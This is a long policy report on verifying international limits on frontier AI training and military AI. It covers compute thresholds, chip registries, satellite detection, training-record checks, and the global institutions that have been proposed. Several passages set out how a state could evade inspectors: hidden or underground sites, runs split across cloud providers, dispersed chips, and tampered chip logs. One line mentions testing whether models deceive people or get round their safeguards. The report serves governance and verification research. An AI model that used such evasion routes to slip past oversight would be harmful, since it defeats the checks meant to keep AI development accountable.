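Finally, no single state should be able to stop an inspection or a finding. A forum that works by consensus can still produce a treaty with this rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention came out of such a forum, but it lets its members make later decisions by majority. The United States and Russia accepted that they could be outvoted on chemical weapons, but both had already decided to destroy their stockpiles, whereas neither has decided to give up military AI.

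## Would IAEA-style inspection work for AI?

Inspectors could probably check a limit on the largest AI training runs once engineers have finished the necessary tools, but they could not check most limits on how armed forces use AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a town. A finished targeting program can run on a few chips, and anyone who has it can copy it in minutes.

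### The nuclear analogy as an argument

The case for an "IAEA for AI" rests on four premises:

1. Building the dangerous capability takes a scarce input.
2. Inspectors can count that input.
3. They can get access to it without learning secrets that matter more to the state than the agreement does.
4. States accept inspection because they get something in return.

An IAEA-style inspectorate for AI would track compute, in the form of advanced chips, as the IAEA tracks highly enriched uranium and plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, found that most analyses of the idea stress its limits.

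Inspectors could check the physical resources used to train a frontier model, which partly answers the usual objection that AI is software and cannot be weighed or sealed. Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that all computation needs space and energy, and that US export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Their argument is weaker for a finished model, because a thief who copies it does not need the chips used to train it.

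Another objection is that chips are only a proxy for capability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no equivalent measure for AI capabilities. A given amount of weapons-grade uranium is about as dangerous in one country as in another, whereas two developers using the same compute can produce models of very different ability. By counting chips, inspectors can therefore learn that someone may be building a powerful model, but not what the model can do.

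### How big is a forbidden training run?

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips a developer needs depends on how fast they work and how long the developer will wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹. The run therefore takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 MW.

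*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. The table applies this limit to four possible rules.

| Largest legal run (operations) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very probably |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably, unless the builder hides it |
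| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed specify a compute limit above which training would be illegal. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The strictest limit would prevent more of the dangerous models, but the hardware needed to violate it would fit in a few shipping containers, which would make violations harder for inspectors to detect.

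A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes about 7,900 chips and 11 MW over one year, or about 4,000 chips and 5.5 MW over two. Satellites might miss a 5.5 MW facility, though the model could be outdated by the time it was finished.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would find it easiest to count chips at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body could give every new chip an identity number and track its owner and location in a registry until the chip is destroyed.

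The registry would also need to check each chip's location. Servers at known places can send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. If an owner unplugged the chip, the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

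Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips could perform about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time, so if one such run were the "significant quantity", about 30 significant quantities would be missing from the accounts at the start. A treaty that made owners declare their chips would shrink the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

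Satellite images could be used to look for undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s usually has a row of cooling towers beside a fairly small building, an unusual combination. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help, because a steady 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

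These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

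Such a site needs builders, electricians and engineers, so insiders may be the best source of information about it. Governments can also pay them for what they know. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. But an informant in a secret state project would risk far more than a job, and guards could stop staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews, which would give every employee a chance to talk.

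### Checking what the chips do

Most large data centres would be legal, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing. Visits can confirm how many chips a site has, but a visit every few weeks would be too infrequent to monitor this. A declared site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and one with 300,000 could do so in under ten. Larger sites are easier to find, but they leave inspectors less time to respond. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks some important changes might take only hours or minutes, though he says nobody knows yet.

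Inspectors would therefore need records that the chips produce as they run. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to create them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights. Under Shavit's plan, software on the chips would save a snapshot of the weights at intervals and compute a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the snapshot but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors would hold the hashes. They could later pick a few intervals at random and require the developer to produce the snapshots and training data. A trusted group of computers would rerun the training for those intervals and check that the weights came out the same, apart from small numerical differences.

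Suppose a developer saves a snapshot every hour for 90 days and fakes 10% of the 2,160 intervals. If inspectors re-run 20 of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the check takes less than 1% of the original computing. Even so, if the original run used 32,000 chips, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 27 days to re-run those 20 intervals.

Sampling also works across a whole country. If a secret run uses 32,000 of a million registered chips and inspectors check the logs of 100 chips chosen at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one used in the run. This is far better than the IAEA can do with plutonium accounts at a large reprocessing plant. But the 96% figure assumes that nobody can falsify the logs and that the secret run uses registered chips.

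Re-running samples can show that a declared run happened as described, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could estimate a site's total computing from its power use and subtract the declared work, much as the IAEA calculates material unaccounted for. Measurement error is a problem here too. If 100,000 chips run for 90 days and the estimate is off by 5%, the error is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide an entire run that the two stricter proposals would ban. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

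Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips, or between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that covers a whole cluster, so inspectors would not have to monitor each chip separately. It would not help them find undeclared clusters.

The table shows how ready the main methods are. It is based mostly on ratings from Ansari and from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

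| Method | What it could show | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who has each chip, and roughly where | Needs engineering but no basic research | Use old or smuggled chips |
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has | Ready | Hide the site, or train between visits |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared sites | Ready for coarse detection | Hide the cooling, or use many small sites |
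| Records on the chip | What each chip has computed | Needs research | Tamper with the chip |
| Network taps and re-running samples | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs research | Design code or data that passes the test |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know | Ready, but with uncertain results | Keep the staff small and loyal |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Secure meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. H100s already have counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are not secure against tampering by the chip's owner.

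Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because states could combine six largely independent kinds of check, including national intelligence. If the checks were fully independent and each had only a one-in-three chance of catching a violation, the chance of at least one catching it would be about 91% (1 − (2/3)⁶). Full independence is unlikely, since a government that controls the site, the staff and the power supply could interfere with several checks at once. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to evade the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

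### Which IAEA tools carry over?

Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considered how hard each equivalent would be to build, how much international cooperation it would need, who would want it and how long it would take. She discusses three in detail, one rated high, one medium and one low.

She gave the high rating to the agency's Open Source Information System, a database that twice a day collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company.

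Voluntary reporting, in which states tell the agency more than they have to, received a medium rating. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, and could add summaries of the compute they used. But this depends on companies' willingness to disclose information that may harm them.

The itemised inventory received the low rating. A data centre could list its chips, memory and networking equipment, just as a fuel plant lists its uranium, but no international body has the power to make it do so.

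Krawec's ratings measure how soon a tool could be adopted, not how well it would detect cheating. A public database can only collect information that is already public, and a company can omit a violation from a voluntary report. The inventory would do more to expose hidden chips, and its low rating reflects a political obstacle that a treaty could remove. But a treaty could not supply an equivalent of the IAEA's cotton cloths, because a chip carries no residue of the model it helped train.

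### Getting round a limit on training

A developer could hide a large training run by renting chips from several cloud companies and keeping each part of the run below the size that the companies must report. Ansari cites a calculation that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could appear as 58 separate runs of 10²². An international inspector who saw only one company's records would find nothing illegal, so national laws would have to make cloud companies identify their customers and share records with each other.

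A state could also spread its own chips out. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example would fit in about 320 containers, each of which would look like ordinary equipment from above. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let them exchange results less often, only once every 38 minutes in a project called INTELLECT-1. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. Spreading chips out would make satellites much less useful, but the state would still have to obtain all 32,000, so a good registry would remain a serious obstacle.

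Falling compute needs are harder to deal with. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that took 32,000 chips today would take about 4,000 in three years and 710 in five and a half. By Ansari's figures, secure meters could not be widespread before then. A treaty body could lower the limit each year, but it would then have to monitor many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses.

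How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If states want to stop anyone from training a model far beyond today's best, the banned training runs may stay large and visible for some time. If they want to stop anyone from building a model with a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, the training run required will eventually become too small to find.

Developers can also improve an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. This typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. They can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and keep much of the larger model's ability. A limit on new training runs would do little about models that already exist, especially those whose weights are public.

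### Can inspectors look without learning too much?

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this history to argue that technology alone does not settle how much verification is enough. Governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept, and opponents of a treaty can always describe another way to cheat.

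The inspected state also has good reason to fear spying. A rival could use data on a cluster's equipment, power use and network traffic to learn how quickly the country can expand its computing, where the bottlenecks are and how its leading company trains models. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying releases less data, which raises the other side's doubts and leads it to demand more access. Better analysis software can make this worse, because if it can detect a forbidden training run in the data, it can also extract more secrets.

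It could help to use an information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors an agreed answer without showing them the data behind it. The trusted cluster that re-runs samples could work this way, receiving the weights and training data but reporting only whether the results match. But both sides would have to trust the hardware. Chinese officials would be unlikely to put their best model on American-designed chips unless their own engineers could examine the chips for hidden access. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop this kind of trusted hardware.

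Military sites would need separate rules. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel submarines, because the fuel has a military use but does not go into a weapon. Governments would probably insist on a similar exemption for data centres that handle intelligence or military planning. An unlimited exemption would make the agreement useless, since a state could put 32,000 chips in one of these sites and train any model there without inspection.

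States could instead limit the number of exempt chips. With a cap of 5,000, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 19 months, even if the military used the chips for nothing else. Inspectors could count the chips going in without seeing how the military then used them. But armed forces may want far more than 5,000, and a higher cap would allow a much faster secret run.

### What would states get in return?

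A country that cannot make advanced chips might well accept monitoring in order to buy them, as states accepted safeguards to get civilian nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining IAEA-style oversight with verification on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues add that American chip companies could sell more if the government could verify how customers used the chips, because it would then have less need to ban sales to whole countries.

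This bargain would not be enough for the two leading rivals. The United States does not need access to Chinese AI. China wants American chips but is trying to make its own so it no longer depends on them. Each can mainly offer the other restraint or early warning. Daley thinks both might value early warning if neither expects a lasting lead. If the leading country believes it can win permanently, it has little reason to warn anyone.

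The most basic objection is that states do not agree on the danger. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argues that states need a shared view of a threat before they act together, and that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. Wasil adds that the bombs dropped in 1945 made the nuclear danger obvious, while experts still disagree about the danger from AI. More evidence of harm has emerged since Stewart and Wasil wrote, including the Hugging Face break-in. Stewart's point about agreement still stands, because this evidence has led only to a planned US-China channel for reporting incidents.

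*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a partial answer. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states extended them over the following decades. Governments could likewise start with chip registries and test inspections before they agree on limits. Starting early would save time later, since the tools take years to develop. It would not by itself make the United States or China accept a limit, just as the early nuclear safeguards did not cover the superpowers' own weapons.

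### Which kinds of military AI could inspectors reach?

Of the four things to govern, inspection could work best for frontier AI, mainly for new training runs that need thousands of chips for months. The first premise largely holds for such runs, and the second holds for registered chips. The other two depend on information barriers that nobody has fully built and on a bargain that the United States and China have not made.

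Inspectors could count autonomous weapons but would struggle to tell what their software does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with a Cold War missile treaty, under which inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked alike, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. There is no comparable physical difference between two identical drones when only one has software that lets it search for its own targets.

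CSET's *AI Verification* suggests a partial substitute. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved software and attach a sensor that picks up the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off as it runs. A change in those signals might reveal that someone had replaced the program. But inspectors would first have to understand the approved program, and an army would have to leave a rival's sensor on its weapons.

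Decision-support systems are even harder to inspect because they run on ordinary military computers and because the time an officer spends on each target matters as much as the software. Nuclear command systems are too secret for outside inspection.

A limit on frontier training could still slow some military uses, such as cyberattacks that depend on the most capable models. It would not stop an army from developing better software for recognising tanks. If training that software took 10²¹ operations, eight H100 chips could do it in less than four days. Sending a 20-gigabyte copy over a fast internet connection would take under three minutes.

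## What new global institutions have been proposed?

Companies, scholars and campaigners have proposed new bodies because no existing one has a mandate to inspect or limit frontier AI. The proposals range in power from a body that would only write reports to one that would let the United States and China stop anyone from training a large model. Most are designed for civilian developers and barely cover armed forces.

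### A panel that only reports

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Experts from around the world would report regularly on what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what risks it poses. The proposal's seven authors include Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

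The proposal deliberately gave the panel no power to regulate or make policy, and called for it to protect trade secrets so that companies would share detailed information. The panel could not demand information, so it would learn of an unreleased model that could break into power grids only if the developer chose to disclose it. The proposal called for stable funding that kept the panel independent, but left the source of that funding and the panel's governance for later discussion. It did not mention military programmes. The UN's scientific panel has a similar design, but its mandate expressly excludes military uses.

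### Testing models before release

A body that tests models could do more, because developers that refused to cooperate might lose customers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up first, and other countries could later build shared standards on it.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, all frontier models, including those built by foreign companies, would have to pass them before being deployed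 in the American market. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Industry would provide most of the money for the body Hassabis proposes. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, though he does not specify how it would vote. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

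Losing the American market would be a strong penalty for many companies, and it requires no treaty. But it would not affect a Chinese developer that sells only at home or supplies the Chinese army. The review is also required only before release, so a company could train a powerful model, use it internally for a year and share it with an intelligence agency, perhaps without ever having to submit it. Hassabis does not mention military programmes, so his plan neither exempts them nor gives testers access to them.

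Demis Hassabis modeled his proposed global AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and overseen by the government (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). US law requires most brokers to join, so FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business.

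Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body without this legal support. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The business site Inc. Russia reported that in October they still disagreed on key questions. Unless a government makes membership compulsory, a company that fails a test could leave and release its model anyway.

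### An international inspectorate

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect AI systems above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict the systems' deployment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the idea in October 2026, when he described three possible outcomes to his staff. The Information first reported his remarks in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and other outlets relayed the details. In the first outcome, an inspectorate would audit powerful models before release and track global compute use. In the second, the leading laboratories would merge. In the third, a single company would build a self-improving AI, gain overwhelming economic power and cut its rivals off from chips. Altman called this outcome "terrible", according to Infobae's *Sam Altman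 advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026).

The accounts differ on what Altman wants. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he favours the inspectorate. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's position is unclear and its leaders mean to choose within a year. The inspectorate would depend on cooperation from the countries that build frontier models, including China. In these accounts, Altman did not specify its voting rules, funding or penalties, or whether it could inspect armed forces. An inspectorate modelled closely on the IAEA could not inspect the armed forces of at least the leading powers, because IAEA safeguards do not cover the arsenals of nuclear-armed states.

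Altman also complained that there were few workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development, and said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. OpenAI had suggested one in 2023, an agreed cap on how much frontier capability could grow each year. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. The request fits Altman's worry about falling behind, since a shared limit would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than one it adopted alone. But it would work only if someone checked that every developer kept to it.

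### One laboratory for everyone

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. Altman's version of a "CERN for AI", which he traced to an old idea of Hassabis's, would merge the leading laboratories or have them work under one organisation that supplied models to the participating countries.

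*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it, share its benefits equitably and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Other developers could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The paper does not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it.

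MAGIC would also be much more secretive than CERN. *Taking control* (2023), which calls it the world's only project of its kind, recommends closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances. It also recommends a worldwide cap on compute so that the consortium's researchers would not have to race anyone.

Without competitors, MAGIC's researchers could take their time. But sharing the benefits would be difficult if a model had military value. Suppose MAGIC built a model that could find flaws in almost any software. Sending every member a copy would give each of them a cyberweapon. If the staff kept the model and only answered members' requests, members would have to trust the staff, and the host country could seize the computers. The moratorium on all other advanced AI development would apply to armies too, but an army could presumably still build narrow AI to select targets.

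### A treaty to halt training

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

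The MIRI draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. At typical training speeds, an unmonitored cluster that size could break the approval rule after about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper limit.

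The upper limit is well below today's frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit would also become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations could achieve in three years what would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

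An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other states. The two countries would have one vote each, so neither could outvote the other. The parties' own intelligence and police agencies would help find existing chips, so national budgets would bear much of the cost. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. Anyone who kept working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt the work, which could presumably include sabotage or force.

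Article I of the draft requires each party to prevent all development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, and makes no exception for armed forces. But most current military AI could continue. Software that recognises tanks, for example, might take 10²¹ operations to train, a tenth of the amount that requires approval.

None of the proposals in the table openly exempts the armed forces. The weaker bodies would simply have no power over them.

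| Proposal | Who would control it | What it could examine | Penalties | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Whatever companies and governments share | None | Not mentioned |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board that includes independent experts | Frontier models before release | Exclusion from the US market | Not mentioned; models never sold would probably escape review |
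| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Whatever members agree to submit | None backed by law | No authority over them |
| Altman's inspectorate | Not specified | Powerful models and use of compute | Not specified | Not specified |
| MAGIC | Member states | All advanced AI, which it alone would build | Members enforce the moratorium | No exemption for advanced AI; narrow AI allowed |
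| MIRI treaty | The US and China at first | Chips, training runs and researchers | Loss of chips, sanctions, disruption | No exemption in Article I; small systems allowed |

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed a body with comparable powers over nuclear energy. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and license and inspect the rest.

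The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone would be too weak, because a state that enriched uranium for electricity could quickly switch to making bombs. If an international authority owned every enrichment plant, any national plant would be proof of cheating. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have the same advantage, since inspectors who found another frontier AI laboratory would not need to establish its purpose to show a violation.

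Baruch added that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and open its territory while the United States still had bombs. The United States and its friends would have had a majority in the new authority, which would have controlled part of Soviet industry. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped the same majority from punishing it. Stalin was also already trying to build a bomb.

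On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before settling the details of control. The United States would not give up its bombs without inspections. In December the Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was of little use without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

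Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the report behind the plan, thought the clause on the veto added little, because punishing a great power would probably mean war under any voting rule. The MIRI draft avoids that dispute by giving the United States and China equal control, but this means the Council could not punish either country without that country's consent.

The order of concessions should be easier to settle than in 1946. The United States and China would halt together, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China could still object that a halt would preserve the American lead in models already trained. States would find MAGIC harder to accept because, like Baruch's authority, it would require them to hand over their most valuable facilities to an organisation they might not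 control.

### Would a powerful body be dangerous?

An organisation that tracks chips and questions researchers could help governments repress people, and one that owned the only advanced AI could dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit the first danger but argue that the current course is worse, because they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit the danger, they would keep the treaty body's powers narrow, share control among states and make its work transparent.

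This is a good defence of a halt, because nobody would have superintelligence during one, but a much weaker defence of MAGIC, which could eventually build superintelligence. MAGIC would need rules to stop its staff, its host country or a majority of its members from seizing control, and its secrecy would make those rules harder to enforce.

### Could the leading companies capture it?

Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose the Standards Authority because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from competition. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since Meta competes with those laboratories and Nvidia sells chips to their rivals. But established companies have a reason to favour tests that newcomers cannot easily afford.

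Hassabis tries to prevent this by exempting weaker models, putting independent experts on the board and eventually having the body write tests that developers cannot see in advance. These measures would protect a small start-up better than a company that has just reached the frontier. They would also work only if the board could overrule the companies that pay for it. A government regulator could protect the board's independence. The companies' own version has no such regulator, so it is less convincing than Hassabis's plan.

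### What would poorer countries get?

A US-led testing body or a two-member council would give most countries no say over a technology that affects them. Supporters mainly propose to offer those countries benefits instead. MAGIC would share its products among signatories, and under the MIRI draft, members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards. But countries that depend on these benefits could lose them in a dispute, and without a vote they could do little about it.

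A better solution would be to let all members elect some of the governing board, as the IAEA does, but the United States and China might not accept being outvoted on inspections of their own companies.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil suggests a more modest role for the UN, providing information and expertise to countries without their own AI specialists. This would be easier to achieve but would not give those countries influence over the leading developers.

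### Can anything start if Washington refuses?

The White House science adviser rejected a global AI regulator at the Security Council in September 2026. Without the United States, a treaty body would lack authority over many of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is ready to halt, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

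Hassabis's plan has better prospects because it begins as an American institution. Altman called it "thoughtful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that was also based on FINRA. By late September, however, the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. One AI leader had told Bloomberg that agreement within the industry would not be enough.

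American leadership would also make other countries less willing to accept the body. China would be unlikely to give its best models to testers working with US security agencies, just as the Soviet Union refused to submit to a nuclear authority with a pro-American majority. An American body could develop good tests for other countries to copy, but China would probably want its own testers to run them.

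### One agency or several?

Nabil argues against a single global AI agency. Autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' lack of computing power are separate problems of arms control, human rights and development respectively. A broad agency would bring disputes over all three into one organisation, although states already struggle to agree on autonomous weapons alone. He would rather have existing UN bodies deal with AI in their own fields, with specialised bodies created later if necessary.

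He also argues that AI depends less on scarce physical materials than nuclear technology does. This is a good reason not to use one inspection system for all AI, though the largest training runs are an exception.

The main objection to dividing the work among specialised bodies is that a frontier model can be used in every field. If a company adapted its chatbot to choose military targets, a human rights body might lack access to the army, while an arms control body might lack access to the company. The bodies could avoid some of these gaps by sharing a register of chips and the results of model tests, but they would still need separate agreements on access to military sites.

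Nabil expects the UN to make more progress on civilian AI, and recent votes support him. But if new institutions covered only civilian uses, the arms race would continue outside them.

Even Scher and colleagues, who put all their rules into one draft, expect states to divide them among several agreements. They point out that nuclear rules developed this way. States agreed on the IAEA's Statute in 1956, the NPT took effect in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on their own arsenals in 1991. Several specialised bodies are therefore more realistic than one agency, but states would have to create them much faster than they created the nuclear ones.

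## Could AI systems do the work of monitors and inspectors?

AI can already sort the images and documents that inspectors review, but it would raise too many false alarms for its alarms to count as evidence of cheating. A more ambitious idea is to let an AI model read secret code or data inside a sealed computer and give inspectors only an agreed answer. Researchers built an early version in 2026 but tested it on public texts, not military secrets.

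### What AI does for inspectors now

In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Someone has to check the camera footage, even though most of it shows nothing happening.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a workshop held in January 2025, names two tasks where AI already saves effort: reviewing surveillance footage, and finding and ranking relevant open-source information. The participants suggested other uses that were still only ideas, such as software that spots unexpected movements of nuclear material or predicts when a camera will fail. For satellite images, they advised the agency to build its own tests first, because a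 model that does well elsewhere may do badly on nuclear sites. The summary gives no error rates for any of these tasks.

The best published figure comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, where a new tool cut the events needing close review from 700 in six months to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each surveillance camera gets its own model because equipment and activities differ so much between plants. Inspectors label some of the images, and the software applies those labels to similar images.

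The 98% reduction measures how much work the tool saves, not how accurate it is. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but the strength of this claim depends on how thoroughly the tool was tested. If a tool found all 30 relevant events in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Misses are especially serious here because people may never look closely at the footage the software discards. Slides from an earlier IAEA technical meeting said that developers should penalise missed events in training. Inspectors could also check a random sample of the discarded footage.

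Newer tools are more flexible. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried general-purpose image models that let a reviewer search footage by typing a description, as reported in *FatCat*. During a training exercise, the software processed images overnight, and participants saw the results on the last day. They liked it, but their approval doesn't show how often it was right. According to Williams, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States is developing Inspecta, a digital assistant with robotic abilities that would take over dull or dangerous inspection tasks.

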